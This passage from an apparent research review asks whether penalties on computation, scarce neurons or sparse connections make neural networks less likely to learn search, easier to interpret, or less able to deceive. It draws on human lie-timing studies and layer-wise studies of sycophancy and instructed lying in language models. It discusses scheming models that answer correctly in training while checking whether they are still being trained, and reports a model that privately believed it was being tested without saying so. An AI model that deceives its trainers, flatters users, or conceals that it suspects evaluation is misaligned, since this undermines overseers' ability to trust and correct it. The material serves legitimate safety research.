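A penalty on time also rewards shortcuts. Hubinger imagines a model that predicts the motion of spheres in a box. Checking every pair of 100 spheres for collisions takes 4,950 checks. If each sphere bumps into only six neighbors during training, 300 checks are enough, and a speed penalty would favor a model that makes only those. That model would fail once the spheres began to mix. Training examples in which the spheres mix would fix this, so the damage depends partly on how varied the data are. Hubinger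 also points out that people generalize well, even though the human brain has a lot of memory but is slow at taking steps in sequence, which should favor quick methods over compact ones.

### What developers would have to add

The sceptics are therefore mostly right that ordinary training doesn't favor faster computation, but mostly wrong that it doesn't favor simplicity. Networks favor simple functions even before training, and weight decay favors circuits that need a smaller norm. If Jacot's link between norm and circuit size holds approximately for ordinary weight decay, it may also somewhat discourage computations that need a large circuit. But ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for using more of the layers it already has, or for activating more neurons.

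*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists three penalties that developers could add to the loss: one on the total size of a network that grows during training, one on the average number of activations per task, and one on an estimate of the network's depth. Double descent is most likely to be a problem for the penalty on total size, because that penalty directly favors the smallest network that can do the task. Computation is easier to penalize in reasoning models, because the length of their written reasoning can vary from task to task, and some developers do penalize that length.

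Hubinger thinks more pressure for speed would probably make models safer. It might also make them less capable, and if so, he isn't sure it's the best option for developers who are willing to give up some performance for safety.

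## Whether limits replace search with rules of thumb

Pressure for speed might also make models safer by stopping them from searching at all. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalizing a model's running time makes training less likely to produce a learned optimizer, while penalizing its description length makes one more likely.

Suppose a network trains on one long maze. A general procedure for finding a path through any maze takes fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn. Training that strongly favors short programs might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, even though the network has seen only one. A penalty on running time instead favors rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as "turn left at the fountain", because a search repeats its work on every run, while training can do that work in advance and store the results.

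Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. The claim about the smallest circuit is doubtful as a general rule. A table of answers for every 40-bit input has about a trillion entries. A circuit that simulates t steps of a program needs on the order of t² gates, so a 10,000-step search needs around 100 million. A set of rules could still be smaller than the search circuit, as Rohin Shah expected, but it would have to be far more compact than a table.

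The difference between search and rules of thumb matters for goals because a model that searches works out its actions from its objective, so it can find new actions in a new situation. Rules of thumb include only responses that worked in training. For example, in a maze with blue doors, an agent that searches for red things would plan a route to the nearest red thing, while an agent that turns left at fountains might get lost. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent aims, but say it's unclear whether search is sufficient or even necessary.

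### What a time limit does to search

Their paper includes a toy model of when training would produce search. It measures optimization in bits, and each bit halves the set of options, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of about 1,000. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning rules, but has to divide them among N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then gets

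(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 100 bits for each kind, and search alone provides 10. With 1,000 kinds, rules provide only one bit for each, while search still provides 10. Tic-tac-toe is like the first case because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, while chess and Go are more like the second.

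The model doesn't penalize running time, but a limit is easy to add. If the network has time to consider only eight options, search can contribute at most three bits. With 1,000 kinds of situation, combining this limited search with rules provides 3.7 bits, while rules alone still provide one bit. The limit makes the search shallower and the performance worse, but using search is still better than relying on rules alone.

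### When people stop planning

Psychologists distinguish planning, which considers an action's consequences, from habit, which repeats actions that were rewarded before. One test uses rats that have learned to work for food. Experimenters make the food less desirable, either by pairing it with something unpleasant or by letting the rats eat their fill, and then see whether the rats still work for it when none arrives. Moderately trained rats work less, while extensively trained rats carry on as before.

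Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain this as a sensible use of time. In their model, the habit system stores an estimate of each action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. Planning takes a time τ, during which the animal could have earned rewards at its average rate R. The animal plans only when

value of perfect information > R × τ

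The left side is the animal's average gain from knowing an action's true value. Suppose action A is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7, and action B is worth 4. Acting on habit, the animal would pick A, whose average value is 5. Knowing A's true value helps only if it is 3, when switching to B gains 1, so the information is worth 0.5 on average. If planning takes two seconds and the animal normally gets 0.1 units of reward per second, it gives up 0.2 by planning. That is less than 0.5, so planning is worthwhile. At 0.4 units per second it would give up 0.8, so it should act on habit.

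After long training, the estimate for A might range only from 4.8 to 5.2. Learning more about A would then not change the animal's choice, so it stops planning, and its habits don't adjust if someone spoils the food. The model also fits the finding that animals choosing between two equally good options stay sensitive to such changes even after long training. The estimates for the two options continue to overlap, so it is still useful to know which is better. The model assumes that planning always gives the right values, which is unrealistic for some tasks.

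A shortage of mental capacity has a similar effect in people. *The Curse of Planning*, a 2013 experiment by Ross Otto and colleagues, used a two-step game. The player picks one of two images, each of which leads to its own pair of further images 70% of the time and to the other image's pair 30% of the time. The player then picks an image from the pair that appears and may win a reward, with chances that drift during the game. Suppose the first choice leads to the less likely pair, and the player wins. A player acting on habit would tend to repeat the first choice, while a planner would switch, because the other image is more likely to lead back to the pair that produced the reward.

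In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto and colleagues found that people relied more on habit while doing a demanding second task. This reliance changed from trial to trial with the demands on them, and their response times reflected how much computation their strategy required.

Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, repeated the experiment with 22 people new to the game. For the second task, players had to remember two numbers printed in different sizes and then say which side had shown the larger size or the larger value. The researchers described each player's strategy by a weight between 0 (pure habit) and 1 (pure planning). The second task lowered this weight by 0.12 on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21), so people moved only part of the way toward habit.

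When another 23 people first practiced the game for two days without the second task, adding it on the third day made no detectable difference to the weight they gave to planning. Economides and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that planning may have come to need less capacity, or that players may have planned right after each trial and stored the result for the next one.

The game may also have given people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* argues that the original version involves no real trade-off between accuracy and effort, and finds that people plan more when planning earns more.

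A longer game allows for something in between. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, had two groups of 15 people play about 400 rounds of a three-stage version, with a reward hidden at one of four end points. One group had two seconds for each response and the other had 0.7 seconds. The researchers looked for a strategy that plans k steps ahead and then relies on habit:

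r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k × stored value of what comes next

The r's are the rewards the player foresees, and γ discounts them for delay. Under time pressure, people relied more on looking one step ahead and using a stored value for the rest. But the description that best fit first moves included no pure habit in either group. At the second stage, where only one step remained to plan, habit had a weight of 0.37 in the slow group and 0.59 in the fast group.

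Less time made planning shallower without eliminating it, as in the toy model with 1,000 situations. The people in these experiments could already plan and form habits, so the results concern which method a brain uses, not which one training creates. The results also don't test the claim about description length. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes habits as simpler associations between a stimulus and a response. In games this small, a penalty on length might favor habits too.

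### Shallow networks and their shortcuts

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a limit on steps changes the method a neural network learns. An automaton is a simple machine that changes state as it reads symbols, such as a switch that flips at every 1 and ignores every 0. The obvious way to find its state is to update it one symbol at a time, but for 100 symbols that takes 100 steps, more than a transformer with 16 layers can do in one pass.

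Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow any automaton for T steps with a number of layers that grows only as log T, so it doesn't need one layer per step. The first layer combines neighboring symbols into their joint effect, the next combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so 100 symbols take about seven rounds. A switch that flips at each 1 is easier still, because a single layer can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, which is all that determines the switch's position.

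They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Memorization can't explain this, because training used at most a million sequences, and even an alphabet of two symbols allows about 10^30 sequences of that length.

But the networks failed on unusual sequences. Training sequences for the switch were half 1s on average, and accuracy fell when the proportion changed. A network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd would fail this way. A random sequence of 100 symbols contains 80 or more 1s about once in 1.8 billion tries, so the network has no chance during training to learn whether 83 is odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and reuse the same weights, stayed perfectly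 accurate, as did transformers that wrote out the intermediate states and had a built-in bias toward recent symbols.

Following an automaton doesn't involve searching for a good action, so these networks didn't replace a planner. The limit was also a hard cap rather than a penalty for using more compute. Still, the shallow networks learned a method that worked almost only on familiar inputs in place of one that works at any length, and tests on familiar inputs would not have revealed the difference.

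Language models also seem to use rules of thumb for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models and concluded that the models neither store every answer nor carry digits. When Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some possible answers, and together they make 158 the most likely.

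About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of a layer, were enough for accurate answers. Of these neurons, 91% followed a rule the researchers could recognize. Disabling all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, to see whether the rules had displaced an earlier method. The earliest version they examined was the first that was good at arithmetic, saved after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. In every version, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign of an earlier general method.

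This is weaker evidence about efficiency, because the researchers didn't vary the number of layers or penalize computation. Gradient descent may produce many small rules more easily than one procedure. These models also process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes carrying digits harder, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

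### Networks that learn to plan anyway

Some networks learn to search even though no one built search into them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) discusses a network that learned, from rewards alone, to propose and evaluate sequences of future actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Rules of thumb are risky in Sokoban because one bad push can make a level impossible. Hubinger and colleagues had expected recurrent networks to be more likely than other networks to become learned optimizers, because they can carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

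A fixed number of steps per move therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning to plan. A penalty on each step might, but recent work on limiting computation is mostly about how an agent should ration planning. *When to Plan* (2026) is about learning to choose between quick reactions and planning, and *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) is about learning how much to plan when decisions must be made in real time. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes a method that drops compute-heavy branches of a search early. It also describes Voyager, an agent that keeps a library of skills so that it doesn't have to plan the same thing twice.

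### Whether less search is safer

Voyager's library shows that a search can produce rules, which is one problem with treating rules as the safe alternative. Something similar may happen in people. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto) reports four experiments suggesting that the planning system trains the habit system by replaying past experience.

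If a planner searches for a way to steal a diamond and finds that it should cover the camera first, a second network trained to copy the planner could learn the rule "cover the camera, then take the diamond." The copy would then pursue the planner's goal without searching. A penalty on running time could have the same effect if it made the search happen during training instead of at run time, because in familiar situations the stored rules might produce the same actions the search would have chosen.

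The planner and the copy would behave differently in unfamiliar situations. If someone moved the camera, the planner could find another way to cover it, while the copy might reach for the wrong spot. Rules are therefore probably safer where doing harm would take a new plan with many steps. But they also fail in ways nobody intended, as when a network can't tell whether 83 is odd. Rules can also be slow to correct. A planner can change its behavior as soon as it learns the food is spoiled, but the overtrained rat keeps working for it.

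A planner that looks a few steps ahead and then relies on stored values can find new routes, but it could still head for outcomes whose stored values are high but out of date. The less time it has to look ahead, the more the stored values determine what it aims for.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many separate systems on narrow tasks, instead of one system on everything, as another way to discourage search. In the toy model, rules alone became the better choice when the number of kinds of situation was cut from 1,000 to 10, but not under the limit of eight options.

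## Whether scarce neurons or connections make a network harder to read

To find out whether a network searches or follows rules of thumb, researchers have to work out what its neurons and connections do. A shortage of neurons can make this harder, because the network may use each one for several purposes. A network that is short of connections tends to keep those purposes separate, which can make it easier to read.

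### Five features in two units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in German". A network would be easy to read if each neuron responded to one feature, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored a possible reason, superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

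Their simplest example takes in five numbers, one for each feature, squeezes them into two units, and tries to recover the original five. Each feature has a direction in the plane formed by the two units. If x is the input and W holds the directions, the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a constant for each output and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the total, over all examples, of

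Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The network stored more features when each one occurred less often. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

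To see why, suppose the features matter equally, b is zero, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. In the pentagon, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four should be zero, so the squared errors add up to 1.5. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which reduces the error to 0.19. A network that stores only two features has an error of 1 when the feature present is one of the three it dropped, which comes to 0.6 when averaged over the five features. The pentagon therefore has the lower error only with the ReLU.

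The network does badly when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their directions add up to an arrow pointing at feature 2. The network then outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 each for features 1 and 3. Two or more features coincide in about 8% of examples if each is present 10% of the time, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for rare features, and language has many of them. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

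A researcher can't tell what the value of a single unit in the pentagon means. If feature 1 lies along the first unit, that unit has a value of 0.31 when feature 1 is weakly present, but also when feature 2 or feature 5 is fully present. The second unit's value would distinguish these cases, but only for someone who already knew the five directions. In a real network, researchers don't know the directions or the number of features. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, because a complete list could help show that the model has no circuit for deliberate deception. With superposition, examining neurons one by one doesn't produce that list.

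The units in this example have no ReLU of their own, so nothing ties a feature to a particular unit. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on ten features, with a ReLU on each of five hidden neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when features were present at least half the time, but each feature used a pair of neurons when features were present at most 4% of the time. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has a different pair, each neuron helps represent four features.

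Networks can also compute with features in this form. In one task, networks had to find the absolute values of 100 numbers with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses one neuron for a number's positive values and another for its negative values, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When non-zero values were rare enough, the trained networks mixed many numbers in every neuron and still approximated the answers.

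### Whether large networks do the same

The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it large models have. Nick Cammarata, who helped find what researchers took to be the original example, now thinks they misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he revisits InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

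He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is close to a direct test of whether scarce neurons make a network hard to read. All of them were broadly legible. In the smaller networks, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind, but the smaller networks didn't seem to combine unrelated things in one neuron.

This may not contradict the toy model. Its features were independent of one another, so the network had no broader categories to use when it lacked room for every feature. Kinds of car have a lot in common, so a network loses less by merging them than by merging cars with cats. Scarcity might therefore produce coarse concepts where the data contain natural groups and superposition where they don't.

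Cammarata's essay is informal, and he calls its claim a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, likewise finds that neurons have short descriptions and that researchers can predict when the neurons will fire.

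Part of the earlier confusion may have come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", which is part of the name of the program John the Ripper and the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

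The connections between neurons or features may be hard to read even if each neuron or feature is clear. Features in a transformer communicate through a shared channel that has fewer dimensions than there are features, so their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features can appear strongly connected even if they never occur together. Such a connection does nothing useful and may do harm, but someone reading the weights could mistake it for part of the model's method. The argument that scarce neurons make large models hard to read is weaker than it seemed in 2022, at least for single neurons, but the argument about connections still holds.

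### Holding most connections at zero

Researchers have also tried making connections scarce on purpose. In an early attempt called brain-inspired modular training, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (*Seeing is Believing*, 2023) placed a network's neurons in space and penalized each connection in proportion to its length. On simple tasks such as computing a formula, the networks formed modules visible in a drawing of the connections. Modular wiring doesn't guarantee readable neurons, though, because the spatial networks that Achterberg and Akarca trained had modules whose units still responded to mixtures of variables.

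Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a much stricter limit to small language models trained on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activity at each point in the network, so part of the improvement in readability may come from that second limit.

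To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it. They gave every neuron or channel (one of the numbers that carry information through the network) an on-off switch and adjusted the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the number left on. Anything switched off stayed frozen at its average activity. The search continued until the circuit just reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

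Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also disabled only the parts in a circuit and left the rest of the network running. The model then did much worse on the task, so the rest of the network couldn't make up for the loss of the circuit.

One circuit decides how to close a string. In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for double marks. The model does this in two steps:

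1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

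The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and does the task almost perfectly. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Someone who understands this can predict where it will fail. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did make this mistake. So did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

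Gao and colleagues studied three of the easiest cases by hand. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 other connections, not counting some parts that the researchers left out. The circuit would probably be hard to trace without knowing the task. In more complex tasks, several nodes still shared a concept and also had other functions.

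### How much of a sparse network people can read

A small circuit for a chosen task could still use connections that do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a clear purpose across all of a model's training data. They set one weight to zero, collected the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. In one model, zeroing a particular weight changed predictions most around words such as "called" and "shouted".

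They then tested the rule on new text. It passed only if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. They rejected rules that applied to more than half the text as too broad.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
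| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same design and training text. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable rule as a weight in the dense one. Part of the difference is because dense models spread computation over so many weights that removing one rarely has much effect, which leaves little for a rule to describe. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the non-zero weights had no rule that passed the strictest test.

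Gao and colleagues report that their more readable sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. When they kept the total size fixed but allowed fewer connections, the models became easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability.

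The researchers don't expect anyone to build sparse frontier models, so they also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and added components that translated activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

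Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into text. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

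### Why the two results are compatible

The five features from the toy model show that scarce units and scarce connections can have opposite effects. The pentagon uses only two units, but nearly every feature has to connect to both of them, for both input and output, which takes at least 18 connections. Giving each feature its own unit takes five units but only 10 connections. A limit on units therefore favors the pentagon, while a penalty on connections favors giving each feature its own unit.

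In a larger network, a million connections could link 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others if every possible connection were used. If only one possible connection in 1,000 is used, a million connections can link about 32,000 neurons to 32,000 others, and each neuron has about 32 incoming connections instead of 1,000. The sparse network has enough neurons to represent features separately and too few connections per neuron to spread each feature widely.

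Some features can still share a unit when connections are scarce. Two features that point in opposite directions along one unit need no more connections than two features with a unit each. In the string circuit, for example, one neuron is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. It is still easy to read because the two features are closely related and never apply to the same mark.

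Activity is another resource that can be limited. Elhage and colleagues found that penalizing activity in their toy models removed superposition but made the models' errors larger. This fits the earlier theorem about energy use and non-negative firing.

### The shortest description and the clearest one

A compressed text file is shorter than the original, but nobody can read it without unpacking it first. Good compression removes the repetition and visible patterns that readers often rely on. A short program can also be hard to follow if it reuses the same parts for unrelated purposes.

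When Gao and colleagues kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and made the network larger, it became easier to read and better at predicting code. But a larger network needs a longer description, because the description has to record which of the possible connections are in use. Specifying a million connections takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible ones, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. The number of weight values to store is the same in both cases.

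Removing connections from a network of fixed size also made it easier to read, even though removing them shortens the network's description. Readability in these experiments therefore depended more on how many connections each neuron had than on the total number of bits in that description. A simplicity prior could favor a readable network or an unreadable one, depending on whether it saved bits by removing connections or by sharing neurons.

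Current hardware doesn't favor the readable kind of network, with few connections, because chips usually multiply by the zero weights too. Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 chip of about 989 trillion operations per second for multiplying solid blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion for everything else. They found that skipping the zeros was faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were non-zero. For most networks, removing connections therefore saves little or no computation, while adding neurons to keep features apart requires more.

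Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition could stop being the most efficient arrangement if the amount of computation depended on how many neurons were active. Mixture-of-experts models partly work this way, since they divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. If inactive neurons used no computation at all, a developer could split a shared neuron into separate ones without adding computation, and superposition would probably lose its advantage.

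## How much extra computation deception takes

A penalty on time discourages deception only if deceiving takes extra time during training, so it matters how much extra time it takes. Researchers can't yet read a network completely enough to count the steps it spends on deceiving its trainers. The evidence so far is indirect, and comes from how long people take to lie and where false answers appear inside language models.

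### The time people need to lie

Psychologists measure how much longer it takes to lie by having people answer many simple questions at a computer. In one common design, the color of each question tells them whether to answer truthfully or falsely. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies of instructed lies, with 3,307 participants. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. The standardized effect was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. An effect of 1.05 means the average difference in response time is about as large as the spread of the differences from person to person. If those differences follow a bell curve, roughly 85% of people are slower when they lie.

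None of the 114 studies found that people were faster when lying by a statistically significant margin. But the size of the gap varied widely, from 49 milliseconds in tests where people hide that they recognize something to 180 milliseconds in the test with colored questions. Two older meta-analyses of interviews found almost no gap, with effects of 0.02 and 0.13, though a difference of a tenth of a second is easy to miss in a conversation. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small effects to the use of stopwatches and short conversations, and accept that their own result may not carry over to talking face to face.

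Lying seems to take longer partly because the truth comes to mind first. In one experiment, people pointed at their answers with a game controller, and when they lied, their arms first drifted toward the true answer. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, had people name the color of a square or lie about it. The extra time for lying was greater when people could choose among several lies than when only one was possible, so some of it probably goes into picking a false answer. The extra time was smaller when people decided for themselves whether to lie.

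A scheming model would avoid most of this work during training, because it would give the right answers instead of holding back the truth and inventing false ones. Its extra work would be concluding that right answers serve its other goal and checking whether it is still in training, and the response-time studies don't measure either of these.

Carlsmith's examples of human deception apply best to sabotage, where a model would have to keep up a false story. He says an innocent person can just remember what they were doing on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to make up details and keep them consistent. He sees the same difference in the party game Werewolf, where honest players can reason straightforwardly, while deceptive players have to work out what an honest player would say and also pursue their own aim.

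### Whether a shortage hurts liars more

If lying uses mental capacity, reducing the available capacity should slow liars more than honest people. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 21 studies and 792 participants. The studies added a mental load, such as a memory task, a deadline or a foreign language.

| Condition | True answers | Lies | Gap |
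|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

Under cognitive load, the extra time needed to lie fell from about 18% of the time for a true answer to about 14%, because load slowed true answers but barely changed the time for lies. The standardized effect of load on this gap was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.02). Two studies found that load significantly widened the gap, eight found that it narrowed it, and the rest found no clear effect. Verschuere and colleagues suspect that load interferes with retrieving the truth. A shortage of computation can therefore hinder an honest system as much as a dishonest one, so a tight limit may not single out the dishonest system.

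All of these people lied because an experimenter told them to. Other experiments let people lie for money, for instance by overstating a die roll that nobody else can see, and test whether haste makes them more or less honest. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 such experiments with 12,711 participants, some of whom had to decide under time pressure, while tired or with something else on their minds. These conditions raised the odds of lying by 46% when the lie took money only from the research budget. If 30% of people would normally lie, about 38% would lie under these conditions. There was no significant effect when the lie took money from another participant.

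Later experiments don't fit this well. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had 40 people report 90 die rolls each while remembering two, five or eight letters. The more letters people had to remember, the lower and so more honest their reports were. But they got the bonus for a roll only if they remembered the letters, so a lie was worth less when the string was long, which could also explain the result. The researchers removed that link in a second experiment. Having more to remember reduced lying in two of their three experiments.

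In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the account of Köbis and colleagues in a preregistered study of 764 people. With a 13-second deadline, 27% cheated, compared with 25% without one, which is not a significant difference. More people cheated when it cost another participant money (30%) than when it didn't (22%), the reverse of what the account would suggest. But the deadline was mild, since people without one took only 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 for people with one.

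Lies take longer to produce, but limiting people's time doesn't reliably make them honest. These findings are compatible because the extra 186 milliseconds a lie takes is only about 1.4% of a 13-second limit, which leaves plenty of time to lie.

### Where false answers appear in a network

Researchers can examine a language model layer by layer to see whether a false answer takes extra computation. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested models on prompts that listed labeled examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, followed by a new item to label. In some prompts, all the example labels were wrong. Models tend to continue the pattern and label the new item wrongly too. The researchers then used the logit lens, which turns the network's internal state after any layer into the answer it would give if it stopped there.

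The wrong examples made little difference in the early layers. At what the paper calls a critical layer, accuracy began to fall with wrong examples while it kept rising with right ones. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised its accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with right examples only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The drop with wrong examples came mostly from attention heads in the later layers that attend to the earlier labels and copy them. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the gap between right and wrong examples on average.

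Here the better answer was available in the early layers, and the false one took more layers. A penalty for relying on later layers, like the early-exit method from the debate about time limits, would have favored the true answer. But GPT-J runs all its layers for every token, so copying took no extra computation. The effect was also much weaker in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, where switching off late layers gained less than one percentage point. Copying someone's mistakes is also very different from deceiving them.

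Follow-up work has studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user or an authority who is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer method to it. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave three models wrong hints that supposedly came from a board-certified physician. The hinted answer overtook the right answer at layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, the hint had no measurable effect before layer 28.

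That looks like working out the truth first and overriding it later, as people do, but other results from 2026 don't fit this pattern. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tracked the effect of a user's opinion in three models. In the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, it found no separate override in the middle layers, and the effect was strongest at the final layer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the user's opinion is represented around layer 12, while the model retrieves the answer only from layer 17 on. If the opinion is already present when retrieval starts, the network doesn't have to produce the right answer and then replace it. Agreeing with the user might then take no more steps than answering correctly, in which case a penalty on depth wouldn't discourage agreement.

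Even where a lie does take extra computation, it may not take extra time. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) examined models that had instructions to lie. Between a user's question and the model's answer there are a few fixed formatting tokens, which carry no content. At these tokens, the middle and late layers were already predicting possible lies, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and only the last layer switched to the formatting token that had to come next. The model has to process those tokens whatever it is going to answer, so this rehearsal was free. (Something similar happened at many tokens when the model was trying to tell the truth.)

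### Longer reasoning and honesty

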